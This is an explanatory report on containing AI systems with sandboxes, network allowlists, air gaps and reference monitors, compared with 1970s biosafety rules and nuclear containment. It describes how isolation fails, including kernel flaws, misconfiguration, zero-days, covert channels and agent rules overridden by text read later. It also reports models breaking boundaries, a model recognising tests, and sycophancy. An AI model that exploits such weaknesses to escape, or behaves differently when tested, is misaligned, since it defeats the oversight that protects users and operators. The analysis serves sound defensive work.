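# Containing AI systems by external limits: sandboxes, access restrictions and how reliable they are

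## What it means to contain an AI system by external limits

AI containment means limiting, from the outside, what an AI system can reach and do, so that its faults have little effect elsewhere. Most methods come from ordinary computer security: isolated machines, blocked network connections, accounts with few permissions, and required human approval for certain actions. Developers rely on these limits when testing new models, as do companies when they let an AI system work with their files and software. Biologists, nuclear engineers and financial regulators faced comparable problems earlier and built their own limits.

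Containment has become more pressing with the spread of agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's analysis *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), several models broke through their intended boundaries in 2026 and acted on real systems without authorisation.

### Why developers lack full control

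In conventional software, a programmer writes the instructions, and another programmer can read them to find out what the program will do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that AI models learn from data instead of following hand-written instructions. A model is a network of simple processing units, and each connection between them has a numerical strength called a weight. During training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. Developers then refine the result, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. They choose the data, the objective and the rewards, but the algorithm sets the weights. Engineers can read the code that runs the finished model, but it mostly describes how to multiply those numbers together, so they learn very little from it about how the model will respond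 to a particular request.

This undermines the usual way of showing that a machine is safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that in aviation or nuclear power, engineers design to a precise specification, the same inputs give the same outputs, and the safety argument rests on checking that each part meets the specification. A large AI model has no full specification of that kind. Its developers train it on a low-level objective, such as predicting the next fragment of text, and discover its capabilities afterwards. Companies that build on another firm's model have a further difficulty, because the supplier may update the model after they have checked it.

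Developers can also give a model written instructions, which usually change its behaviour, but not reliably. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, an advocacy memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that after xAI told its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" and making antisemitic remarks. Elon Musk, xAI's chief executive, said he had tried and failed to correct the problem through the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's words, and he blamed the underlying model. This single episode is weak evidence about instructions in general, but it shows that a developer could not fix a serious fault with the quickest tool it had.

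The remaining option is testing, but a model accepts almost any text as input, and testers can try only a sample. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a review of research priorities in AI safety, concludes that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour, and that a model could behave worse than it did in any test. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed how excessively GPT-4o agreed with and flattered its users. In a large competition the same year, participants found more than 60,000 ways past the protections of 19 AI systems on the market.

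Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently in it. Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models, found that Claude 4.6's outputs mentioned being tested so often that its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of how the model would behave outside a test. Testers sometimes switch off a model's safeguards, such as the refusals, filters and monitors it is released with, to get closer to the worst case. They learn more about what the model can do, but the test environment must then contain a model without those safeguards.

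### Containment and alignment

Containing an AI system means keeping its effects inside a boundary, which is a limit enforced from outside on what the system can reach or do, whatever it intends. Alignment means making the system's own aims and conduct what its developers intend. Researchers work mostly on conduct. Singapore AISI notes that scientists still do not know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have, and that much of the field therefore uses the working definition "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". Suleyman (2025), the head of Microsoft AI, lists "contained" and "value-aligned" as separate properties that a future superintelligence should have.

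Alignment and containment are separate because a system can have either one without the other. Suppose a company uses an AI system to check invoices, and training has left the system with a tendency to alter payment details whenever this makes the totals balance. If the system works on copies and has no access to the payment software, it can spoil a report but cannot move money, so it is contained despite being badly aligned. A second system has no such tendency, but it is uncontained because it holds the password to the company's bank account and has no limit on what it can pay out. Even if this well-aligned system works faultlessly for years, only its own conduct protects the account, and nothing else would stop it from paying a forged invoice.

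Containment limits what a system does directly, but it does much less to limit what people do with the system's output. The first system's report is still wrong, and an accountant who trusts it may make the bad payment by hand.

### Kinds of limit

A language model by itself only produces text. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent turns that text into action. A surrounding program, the runtime, sends the model its instructions and the user's request. The model returns a next step, which may be a request to use a tool, such as searching the web or changing a file. The runtime runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. This loop continues until the task ends or the runtime reaches its maximum number of steps. The agent therefore affects the world only through the runtime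 and the programs it starts, so engineers can place limits on the runtime, on those programs or on the machine that runs them.

| Kind of limit | What it restricts | Example for an agent that repairs software |
|---|---|---|
| Data and credentials | The files, passwords and access keys within the system's reach | The agent has a copy of the code but no password for the live service |
| Network | The other computers it can contact | It can download components from one approved library |
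| Permitted actions | The tools and commands it can use | It can propose a change, but an engineer must approve the release |
| Computing resources | Processor time, memory, storage and spending | The job stops after two hours |
| Physical connection | Cables, radio links and attached machinery | The test computer has no link to any other machine |

A sandbox combines several of these limits in an isolated computing environment, where a program runs with restricted access to everything else. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) note in *AI Sandboxes* that AI researchers also use the word for simulators and virtual copies of physical equipment. The "regulatory sandboxes" in the European Union's AI Act are instead trial schemes in which companies develop and test AI systems under an authority's supervision.

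### How isolation works

Engineers often build a sandbox from containers. A container is a group of programs that the operating system isolates from the rest of the machine. The programs have their own files, process list and often a private network, but they share the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the machine. Containers use few computing resources and start quickly. Their isolation depends on the kernel having no flaw that a program inside can exploit, and on correct settings, since an operator can defeat it by making a sensitive folder accessible inside the container. Singh and colleagues add that the source of a container's image, the packaged set of files from which it starts, also matters.

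A virtual machine isolates software at a level below the operating system it runs on. A program called a hypervisor imitates an entire computer, and a separate operating system runs on the imitation. Software that takes over this inner operating system must still get past the hypervisor to reach the real machine, and a hypervisor usually offers fewer points of attack than a full kernel. The isolation depends on both the hypervisor and the processor, which several virtual machines may share.

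Neither technique determines what the system may contact over a network. The ability of a program inside a sandbox to send traffic to outside networks is called outbound access, and operators usually restrict it with a network allowlist. The operator lists the permitted destinations, and a gateway blocks traffic to all others. This works only if all traffic passes through the gateway, the list is correct, and the permitted destinations are safe. A server on the list also runs software with flaws, and if it can forward traffic, the system may be able to use it to reach destinations that are not on the list.

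An air-gapped machine has no cable or radio link to any other machine. No software setting can undo this isolation, but staff can, by plugging in a cable or carrying over unchecked files on a portable drive.

Any of the software in these arrangements may contain zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker does not know about when someone first exploits them. The operator cannot install a fix that does not yet exist, so even a carefully maintained sandbox may have a way out that its operator cannot know about.

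### Stated and enforced limits

A stated limit is one that the system is only told about, such as an instruction in its prompt not to use the internet. An enforced limit is one that other software, hardware or people impose whether or not the system complies, for example by disconnecting the machine from the internet.

The agents that Pirch and colleagues studied keep much of their guidance, usually including security rules, in plain text files. These files influence the model's output but don't enforce the rules, because only the model applies them. Text the model reads later, such as a web page, can lead it to disregard the rules.

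Stated limits are still useful because enforcement is often coarse. A gateway can stop an agent from sending email, but it cannot easily distinguish a tactful email from an insulting one, so the operator relies on instructions and training for that. The risk is that an operator mistakes a stated limit for an enforced one and sees no need for other safeguards.

### The confinement problem and the necessary opening

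Computer scientists were working on enforced limits long before there were AI agents. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data. The customer can prevent the program from reading anything else on the computer. But the program may still pass the data to the program's owner, and a leak, unlike a wrong answer, generally leaves the customer no evidence. The confinement problem is how to keep an arbitrary program from transmitting information to anyone except its caller.

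Lampson listed ways for the data to get out. The program can write it to storage that the program's owner reads later. It can use a legitimate channel such as the bill for its services, whose figures might encode a few bits or tens of bits of information. It can also use what Lampson called a covert channel, which nobody intended for communication. The program can vary how much computing it does, which changes the speed of the shared computer, and an accomplice running another program can observe the changes.

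Total isolation, which forbids the confined program to call any other program, would close all of these channels. Lampson judged it "quite impractical", because even ordinary input and output involve the operating system. He therefore proposed weaker rules. A confined program may call other programs if they are also confined or the customer trusts them. The customer determines what goes into the bill and the other remaining channels, and the operating system enforces this, if necessary by slowing the program down. Such enforcement can take considerable resources, so a customer who can accept some leakage may prefer to cap its rate. A slow leak matters far less when the secret is a huge file than when it is a short password. Lampson also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

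Lampson's "A Note on the Confinement Problem" treats confinement as a constraint imposed on a program when it runs, not as a property of the program. The idea therefore carries over to AI, since an engineer can disconnect a machine without understanding the weights of the model on it. The fit is imperfect because Lampson was concerned with a program leaking secrets to its owner, who was waiting for them. An AI agent with outbound access can also delete, buy or attack things without an accomplice.

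In practice, an AI system cannot be totally isolated, because it would be useless without some channel through the boundary. A coding agent may need to download software components, and a model under test has to return its answers to the testers. The old proposal to keep a superhuman AI in a box also requires a channel, because somebody must read what the AI writes. Designers can narrow these channels and monitor what passes through them.

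### What makes an enforcement mechanism trustworthy

A mechanism has to check what passes through the opening, and it may be faulty too. The standard account of its requirements comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson observed that existing defences were built to keep outsiders out. A malicious user who already had legitimate access and could write and run programs was harder to defend against. A contained agent is in much the same position, and Pirch and colleagues likewise treat the model as the untrusted user.

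Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what its user may do. It has to meet three conditions:

- It is always invoked. If some programs can run without the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse and test completely.
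- Nobody can tamper with it. A check that a program can alter gives no protection against that program.
- It is small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

The study applied these conditions to GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory, but programs called on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that check suspended. The check was therefore not always invoked. The operating system as a whole could not serve as the mechanism either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to examine completely. Several authorised attempts to break in had also succeeded. Anderson saw limited value in such attempts because, although they reveal flaws, a failed attempt does not show whether the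 system is secure.

The same is true of tests on AI models, and it explains much of the appeal of containment. Nobody can currently examine a large model completely, but engineers can, in principle, fully examine a small enforcement mechanism. With containment, they have to show that the mechanism works rather than that the model is safe. The benefit depends on the mechanism, and many in common use fall well short of Anderson's conditions. A container relies on the kernel it shares, and the Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code. In the four widely used agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, the check on file access ran with the same privileges as the part that processes incoming messages, so an attacker who gained control of that part might be able to interfere with the check. Even a flawless mechanism enforces only its list of permissions, so it will allow traffic to a dangerous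 destination if the list permits it. Anderson also excluded some problems from the scheme, including verifying users' identities, physical security and hardware faults.

Since no single mechanism is certain to hold, designers use several protective layers, arranged so that the failure of one does not defeat the whole. This is called defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares it to using vaccines, masks and hand-washing against infection, none of which is fully effective alone. The benefit depends on the layers failing independently, and a common-cause failure is a single event or flaw that defeats several at once. For example, if an operator runs a container inside a virtual machine behind a network allowlist but administers all three with the same password, anyone who obtains that password can get past every layer.

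## Laboratory containment of microbes since 1975

In the early 1970s, molecular biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow the result, called recombinant DNA, inside a living cell. This cell, usually a bacterium, is the host, and the DNA that carries the foreign genes into it is the vector. Nobody could predict what a bacterium carrying genes from a virus or an animal would do outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the American work, soon wrote safety rules. According to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976), the hazards were speculative, and confidence in the rules rested essentially on scientists' judgment.

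### Asilomar

*Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes a July 1974 letter in which the biochemist Paul Berg and other scientists called for a voluntary moratorium on two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria resistance genes that their species did not already have. The other linked genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that some bacteria can pass to one another.

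In February 1975, about 150 people, including 16 journalists and four lawyers, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether the pause should end. The biologist Matthew Meselson, who campaigned against biological weapons, did not attend. Cobb (2025) argues in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that Meselson's absence weakened the discussion of that threat.

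The participants at the 1975 Asilomar conference agreed that most work on recombinant DNA should go ahead. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out two principles, that researchers should make containment part of an experiment's design and that its effectiveness should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The participants expected the first estimates to be "difficult and intuitive", so they wanted protection to start strict and change as knowledge improved. They described four levels of containment, for minimal, low, moderate and high risk, and listed experiments that nobody should yet do in any existing facility, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

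### Two barriers of different kinds

NIH turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines defined four levels of physical containment, each including the practices of the levels below it.

| Level | Main measures |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice by trained staff |
| P2 | Restricted entry during hazardous work, no pipetting by mouth, precautions against aerosols (fine airborne droplets) |
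| P3 | A separate laboratory at lower air pressure than its surroundings, so that air flows inwards; enclosed cabinets for transferring organisms |
| P4 | An isolated facility with airlocks, showers and changes of clothing for staff, and decontamination of all air and waste |

As a second, biological barrier, researchers had to choose a host and vector that would survive poorly outside the laboratory. Most used K-12, a laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. In earlier experiments, it usually failed to colonise the bowels of people and calves that had swallowed large doses. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) explains that ordinary K-12 systems counted as EK1, the lowest level of biological containment. For EK2, geneticists had to weaken the host or the vector further, for example by making the bacterium dependent on special nutrients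 or sensitive to bile salts.

An EK2 system also had to keep the foreign DNA from surviving in more than one in 100 million host cells under natural conditions. This limit applied to the DNA and not just to the bacterium, because a dying bacterium may pass a plasmid to a hardier one. The drafters therefore suggested mixing the weakened strain with other bacteria, withholding the nutrients it needed, and tracking an easily detected gene in all the strains over time. According to the *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, the drafters chose this limit because laboratories could realistically measure it. EK3 required further confirmation in animals. By January 1977, NIH had certified a few EK2 systems, and nobody had submitted an EK3 system.

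NIH wanted both physical and biological barriers because they fail for different reasons. The lawyer Peter Barton Hutt, commenting on the draft, thought physical containment was too prone to human error to rely on where there was any real risk. A technician who spills a culture or skips a shower can defeat the physical barrier, but the spilled bacteria are still weak. If a mutation makes the strain hardier, the laboratory's filters and airlocks still work. Singer calls the two barriers complementary, "each one serving to control any possible failure in the other". The drafters also let laboratories compensate for less of one barrier with more of the other in some cases. For DNA from animal viruses, a laboratory could use P4 with an EK2 system or P3 with an EK3 system.

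NIH prohibited some experiments even under the strongest combination of containment measures. It accepted that P4 laboratories and a high level of biological containment might hold the organisms, but it judged the possible damage from a failure too great. The biologist Robert Sinsheimer thought the rules as a whole were too weak, because he expected vectors to escape and saw no way to recall them. Donald Brown, another biologist, objected that the rules were too strict. No EK2 vectors existed when he commented on the draft, so requiring them for much of the work amounted to an indefinite moratorium.

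### How NIH relaxed the rules

The rules soon looked stricter than necessary. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson, NIH's director, judged that they had needed revision within six months. The molecular biologists who drafted them had lacked advice from experts on infection, who knew better how unlikely *E. coli* K-12 was to become an epidemic pathogen. NIH had also failed to include a procedure for amending the rules, and the revised version took effect only in January 1979.

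*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) describes the further changes that followed. In January 1980, NIH lowered the physical containment requirements for many experiments with K-12, the strain used in about 80% of studies. In July 1981, it exempted research with K-12 and a few other hosts. Meanwhile, David Baltimore, one of Asilomar's organisers, and Allan Campbell had proposed making the whole code voluntary. NIH's advisory committee rejected this in February 1982, voting 17 to 3 for a version that stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

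The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) still lists cloning in the K-12 strain as exempt unless the DNA comes from organisms in the two highest risk groups. Asilomar's approach of starting strict and loosening later worked here because researchers could study one well-known strain and show that it was feeble. They had no similar reason to relax the handling of smallpox or Lassa virus, which are dangerous without any genetic engineering.

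### Today's biosafety levels

Laboratories now use biosafety levels 1 to 4, which closely resemble the old P levels. Level 1 is for organisms that do not cause disease in healthy adults, and level 2 is for moderate hazards. Level 3 is for agents that can spread through the air and cause potentially lethal infections. Level 4 is for agents that pose a high risk of life-threatening disease for which there is usually no treatment.

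Staff choose a containment level based on how easily the organism infects people, how it spreads, how severe the disease is and what work they plan to do. A procedure that creates aerosols may call for more protection than the organism would otherwise need. The US manual that describes the levels is advisory, although many agencies base their own requirements on it. Laboratories can still partly substitute one kind of barrier for another. NIH's *Appendix G*, part of a later edition of the guidelines, lets high-containment laboratories choose alternative equipment, depending on how much biological containment the host and vector provide.

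### The release at Pirbright

On 2 August 2007, a vet visited sick cattle on a farm in Surrey, England. Tests the next day confirmed foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious disease of livestock. By 4 August, scientists had identified the strain, and the only place in the United Kingdom known to hold it was a site at Pirbright, a few kilometres away. The Institute for Animal Health, a public research body, and Merial, a vaccine company, both worked with the live virus there.

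The weak point was waste water, which both organisations had to release from their laboratories. Investigators found no fault in the laboratories' air pressure or filters. *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus* (Spratt, 2007) describes two stages of waste treatment. Each organisation disinfected its own waste with chemicals and discharged it into shared pipes. The pipes led to a plant where the institute made the waste strongly alkaline and held it for 24 hours before releasing it to the sewer.

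The first stage was probably adequate for the institute's small experiments. But Merial had grown 12,000 litres of the virus in the period when the cattle probably caught it, and its site director agreed that some infectious virus was likely to survive disinfection. Government inspectors knew this could happen, so they counted the pipes as part of the site's highest level of containment. Some of the pipes were about 50 years old. Tree roots had pierced them and manhole covers did not seal properly, according to The Independent's *Government lab blamed for foot-and-mouth*. The investigators thought it most likely that virus leaked into the soil and vehicles carried it towards the first farm.

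The virus from the 2007 foot-and-mouth outbreak differed from Merial's at five positions in its genetic sequence and from the institute's at six, too small a difference to identify the source with confidence. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, thought that live virus had probably entered the drains from Merial. It also found that Merial had met its duty to treat waste before discharge, according to Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* (2007). If the leading explanation is right, the drains could spread the disease even while Merial was following the rules.

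Responsibility for the drains was divided. According to Iain Anderson's *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007* (2008), a public research council owned the site and leased it to the institute, which sublet part of it to Merial. Most of the shared pipes ran under the institute's land, and Merial paid the institute by volume to treat its waste. The two organisations and the environment department, Defra, had discussed replacing the pipes for several years, but nobody had provided the money. The institute's safety officer apparently did not know that Merial's waste was likely to contain live virus.

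Inspection did not make up for this. Defra licensed and inspected the laboratories, but it also paid for about 65% of the institute's work, which Spratt saw as a potential conflict of interest. A separate agency inspected Merial's vaccine production, and the two inspectorates did not exchange reports. There were warnings in 2006, when the institute reported two valve failures that let waste reach the sewer without the full 24 hours of treatment, and heavy rain overloaded the plant in August. The result of Defra's inspection that December was satisfactory overall.

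The disease eventually reached eight premises. Officials declared the outbreak over on 8 September 2007, but a farmer reported a new suspected case three days later. In November, a faulty valve at Merial again let virus into the drains, a failure of the first treatment stage much like the earlier one. This time the drains contained the virus, because the government had made repairs a condition of renewing Merial's licence.

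Spratt recommended that a body independent of the laboratories, such as HSE, should inspect them. In another official review, Callaghan (2007) thought managers were responsible for controlling the risk, but that good regulation could bring the chance of another such escape very close to zero. By 2021, HSE regulated the government's animal disease laboratories at Weybridge under its major hazards regime (National Audit Office, 2021).

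### SARS and the wider record

The virus that causes SARS, a severe lung disease, infected laboratory workers three times after the 2003 epidemic. In Singapore that September, a student working on a different virus caught it from contaminated samples. In December, a researcher in Taiwan caught it while cleaning up a spill in a high-containment laboratory. The most serious case was in Beijing in 2004, where staff worked in an ordinary laboratory with virus they believed they had inactivated. Nine people fell ill, including family and hospital contacts, and one died. People discovered all three escapes because someone fell ill, much as a vet discovered the one from Pirbright.

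Escapes are hard to count because somebody has to notice and report them. From 2004 to 2010, US laboratories holding the most tightly regulated pathogens and toxins sent the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention 727 reports of losses or releases. Eleven involved an infected worker. Roughly 10,000 people a year had permission to use these materials, so there was about one reported infection per 6,000 person-years of permitted access. This rate is rough because some of these people rarely handled the materials and some infections may have gone unrecognised.

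*A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes laboratory accidents as frequent but usually less severe than deliberate misuse. Rare accidents can still be disastrous. The *Sixth Report* of the House of Commons Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills Committee records that the UK's last fatal case of smallpox, in 1978, followed an escape of the virus from a Birmingham laboratory.

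### From biosafety levels to AI Safety Levels

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, borrowed the idea of graded containment in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy defined AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on biosafety levels, which required stricter protections for models with more dangerous capabilities. In May 2025, the company released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them. These protections were mainly meant to prevent people from stealing the model or using it to make weapons, so they were only partly about containing the model's own actions. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its commitment to stop training whenever the required protections were not ready.

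Both schemes match protection to estimated risk, but the risk is harder to estimate for AI. NIH could require a measured survival rate for a weakened strain. The nearest equivalent for a model would be the lack of some ability it needs to cause harm outside its sandbox, which current tests cannot reliably establish. NIH also began with strict rules and relaxed them as evidence accumulated, whereas Anthropic planned to add protections as its models became more capable. Anthropic's approach therefore depends on noticing a dangerous capability in time.

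Microbes also do not search for a way out. A virus that leaks from a drain goes where water, soil and vehicles carry it. Microbes can evolve, which is why the guidelines called for repeated checks that a strain had kept its weaknesses, but their evolution is unplanned. An AI agent can examine its surroundings, try one route after another and use what it learns from each failure. A boundary that has held against accidental leaks for years may therefore fail quickly against such an agent, and biological escape rates cannot be used to estimate how often AI systems will escape.

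Biology also has oversight from outside the research team. Institutional committees review experiments, and in 1978 NIH's advisory committee gained 14 new members, six of whom were not biologists. Anthropic, by contrast, wrote its own safety levels and decided which one applied to each model. Proposed outside inspections of AI laboratories would add an external check, but they might not prevent failures. Outside inspectors at Pirbright had known that live virus might be entering the drains.

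## The reactor containment building

A nuclear power station generates electricity from the heat of splitting uranium atoms. The fragments of these atoms are radioactive and keep giving off heat, called decay heat, after the operators stop the chain reaction. If cooling fails, even after a shutdown, the fuel can melt and release the fragments. Unlike the biologists at Asilomar, who could only estimate their hazards intuitively, nuclear engineers could calculate how much steam and heat a particular accident would produce and design a building to hold them.

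### Successive barriers

The uranium is in ceramic pellets, which trap much of the radioactive material as long as they stay solid. *Nuclear Reactor Risk*, a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes three further barriers. Sealed metal tubes, known as cladding, enclose the pellets. The tubes stand in a steel pressure vessel nine inches to a foot thick (about 23 to 30 centimetres), and the vessel and its pipes hold the cooling water. The containment building, made of steel and reinforced concrete up to several feet thick, surrounds all of this.

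A single accident can break the inner barriers one after another. If a large pipe bursts, the cooling water escapes as steam, the fuel overheats and the cladding ruptures. Engineers therefore design the building to hold whatever comes out, assuming that the other barriers have already failed. The NRC also requires plants to make meltdowns very unlikely. *Nuclear Plant Containment Failure* (Lochbaum, 2016) explains that the rules cover the release as well because even a very unlikely meltdown could be disastrous.

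The containment building is one part of defence in depth. *How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public* (Drouin, 2016) traces the idea to the trench warfare of the First World War and its use in nuclear safety to the 1950s. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) now recognises five levels of defence, which it describes in *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*.

| Level | Aim | Typical means |
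|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent faults | Cautious design, sound construction and maintenance |
| 2 | Stop faults from becoming accidents | Systems and procedures that detect and correct them |
| 3 | Control the accidents that designers anticipated | Emergency cooling and other built-in safety systems |
| 4 | Limit accidents worse than the design allows for | Protecting the containment, for example by venting steam |
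| 5 | Reduce the harm from a release | Emergency response |

The levels are supposed to be independent of one another.

### Specifying and testing the leak rate

No building of this size is perfectly airtight, so US rules specify how much it may leak. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix J to Part 50* defines the leak rate as the percentage of the air in the building, by weight, that escapes in 24 hours. The limit applies at the highest pressure calculated for a design basis accident, which the plant must be able to withstand. For one US plant, according to a specification published by the NRC, the limit is 0.1% a day at 47 pounds per square inch above normal air pressure and 271°F (133°C).

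Operators test the whole building before the reactor first runs and periodically afterwards. They shut the reactor down, pump air into the building and measure how fast it escapes. The building passes if it leaks less than three-quarters of La, which leaves a margin for wear before the next test. A supplementary test checks that the measurement is accurate. Operators may test at a lower pressure, down to half of Pa, if they have first measured the leak rate at both pressures and can convert one result into the other.

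Pipes, cables and people have to pass through the wall, so operators test the seals, airlocks and valves at these openings individually. Their combined leakage must be below 60% of La. Under the standard schedule, operators test most seals and valves at least every two years and airlocks every six months. They must close each valve in the normal way, without tightening it first, and they may not make repairs between the start of the pre-test inspection and the whole-building test. These rules bring the results closer to how the building would perform in an unexpected accident.

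A building that fails two whole-building tests in a row needs more frequent ones. Under an alternative schedule, a good record can extend the interval between tests to as much as 15 years, according to guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the US industry's trade association. The tests measure leakage only up to the calculated peak pressure, so they do not show what would happen if an accident exceeded it.

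### The regulator's risk targets

The NRC also has numerical targets for how often accidents should happen. Lecture notes by Kadak (2008), a nuclear engineer at MIT, give the target for core damage as less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. A country with 100 reactors that only just met this target would expect one case of core damage per century. A second target, usually given as less than once in 100,000 reactor-years, covers large releases early in an accident, before people nearby have time to leave. To meet the second target, a plant that only just meets the first would need to avoid a large early release in about nine out of ten core-damage accidents.

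The NRC decided that these targets should remain "goals" rather than legal limits. An earlier NRC memorandum explains that estimates of a plant's total risk were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. An operator can prove that its building leaks less than 0.1% a day, but it can't measure the frequency of a once-in-10,000-years event and has to calculate it from the failure rates of individual parts. That calculation can leave out events that nobody thought of.

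### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

On 28 March 1979, water pumps failed at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and then stuck open. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* reports that the control-room instruments showed the valve as closed while cooling water escaped through it as steam. No instrument showed the water level in the pressure vessel, so the staff relied on a misleading reading from elsewhere in the system. They cut back the emergency cooling, which made the accident much worse.

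About half of the core melted, but the containment building stayed intact and held almost all of the radioactive material, according to the NRC. The roughly two million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, compared with 6 for a chest X-ray. A small amount of radioactive material did reach the atmosphere, and 700,000 gallons (about 2.6 million litres) of radioactive water ended up in the containment building's basement and in tanks in a neighbouring building, according to NEI's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*. The NRC later strengthened its requirements for isolating the containment. The building protected the public even though the plant's operators misunderstood what was happening inside it.

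In April 1986, operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, lost control of the chain reaction. The reactor had no containment building comparable to Three Mile Island's, so the explosion exposed the core to the open air and released a very large amount of radioactive material. The contrast between the two accidents supports the case for containment, but Chernobyl's was much more violent, and a building designed to contain escaping steam might not have survived it.

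### Fukushima

The accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan is more useful for judging defence in depth, because the plant had containments, backup generators and several cooling systems. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid. The backup generators started, and the safety systems worked as designed.

The tsunami then reached the plant at a height that the operator, TEPCO, estimated at about 13 metres. TEPCO's latest assessment before the accident had allowed for 5.4 to 6.1 metres. Four of the six reactors stood on ground about 10 metres above sea level. The water disabled most of the emergency power supply, the seawater pumps that removed heat, and almost all the batteries that powered instruments and controls. In the IAEA's terms, this was a common-cause failure, in which one flood defeated the first three levels of defence.

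All three reactors that had been running melted down. One of them had a cooling system that could have worked for about ten hours without power. Operators had closed some of its valves just before the flood to avoid cooling the reactor too quickly, and afterwards they had no power to reopen them.

The containments, which were vessels inside larger reactor buildings, depended on the same power supply. Without cooling, steam raised the pressure close to or above the design limit. Venting could relieve the pressure, but the vent valves needed electricity and compressed air, and radiation kept staff from working them by hand inside the building. Operators eventually vented two of the containments but never managed to vent the third. All three failed after long exposure to pressures and temperatures beyond their design. The IAEA nevertheless judged that they had performed their intended function,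 because they had withstood conditions up to their design limits and probably reduced the release.

Hydrogen from the damaged fuel leaked into the surrounding reactor buildings and exploded in three of them. One was Unit 4, which had no fuel in its reactor; the hydrogen had come from Unit 3 through a shared ventilation pipe. The operators had lost their instruments, and the explosion led them to wrongly suspect that the used fuel stored at Unit 4 was overheating, so they diverted people and equipment to cool it.

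Units 5 and 6 survived largely because of one generator. Four of their five generators were cooled by seawater and stopped when the flood wrecked the pumps. The fifth was air-cooled, and it and its electrical switchgear were located where the flood did not damage them. Staff used it to power cooling equipment for both reactors. Another seawater-cooled generator would probably have failed with the rest, so the fifth helped because its design and location were different.

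Before the Fukushima accident, Japanese regulators did not require operators to reassess all the hazards at a site when new evidence appeared. In World Nuclear News' *Complacency contributed to Fukushima accident, says Amano*, the IAEA's director general partly blames a widespread assumption that such an accident was "simply unthinkable". People who assume the worst case cannot happen have little reason to check whether their backups would survive it.

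### The mathematics of layers

Suppose a plant has two barriers, and each fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail on the same occasion is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each barrier's failures have a cause that disables both. The chance of losing both becomes:

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.001081

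This is about one in 925, more than ten times worse than the independent case. The first term multiplies a barrier's failure rate, 0.01, by the share of failures with a common cause, 0.1. Each of these failures disables both barriers, so the term doesn't include a second failure rate. The second term covers the remaining nine-tenths of failures, which occur independently at a rate of 0.009 for each barrier, so the chance that they coincide is 0.009 squared. The calculation follows the beta factor model, which assumes that a common cause makes every component in the group fail, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains.

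Shared causes dominate because separate failures rarely coincide. In this example, the first term is about 12 times the second. Adding a third barrier with the same weakness would reduce the second term to less than one in a million, but the first would stay at one in 1,000. Cutting the barriers' overall failure rate to a tenth while the common share stays the same reduces the first term only to a tenth. To do better, engineers have to reduce the common share, for example by using different designs, locations and power supplies.

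*Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates* (Degonish, 2026) uses US records to estimate failure rates for emergency diesel generators. One generator fails to start about twice in 1,000 attempts. If failures were independent, two would fail together about five times in a million. A shared cause stops both an estimated 13 to 32 times in a million, depending on assumptions about how plants test them. Shared causes account for only about 1% of failure events but most of the risk of losing both generators.

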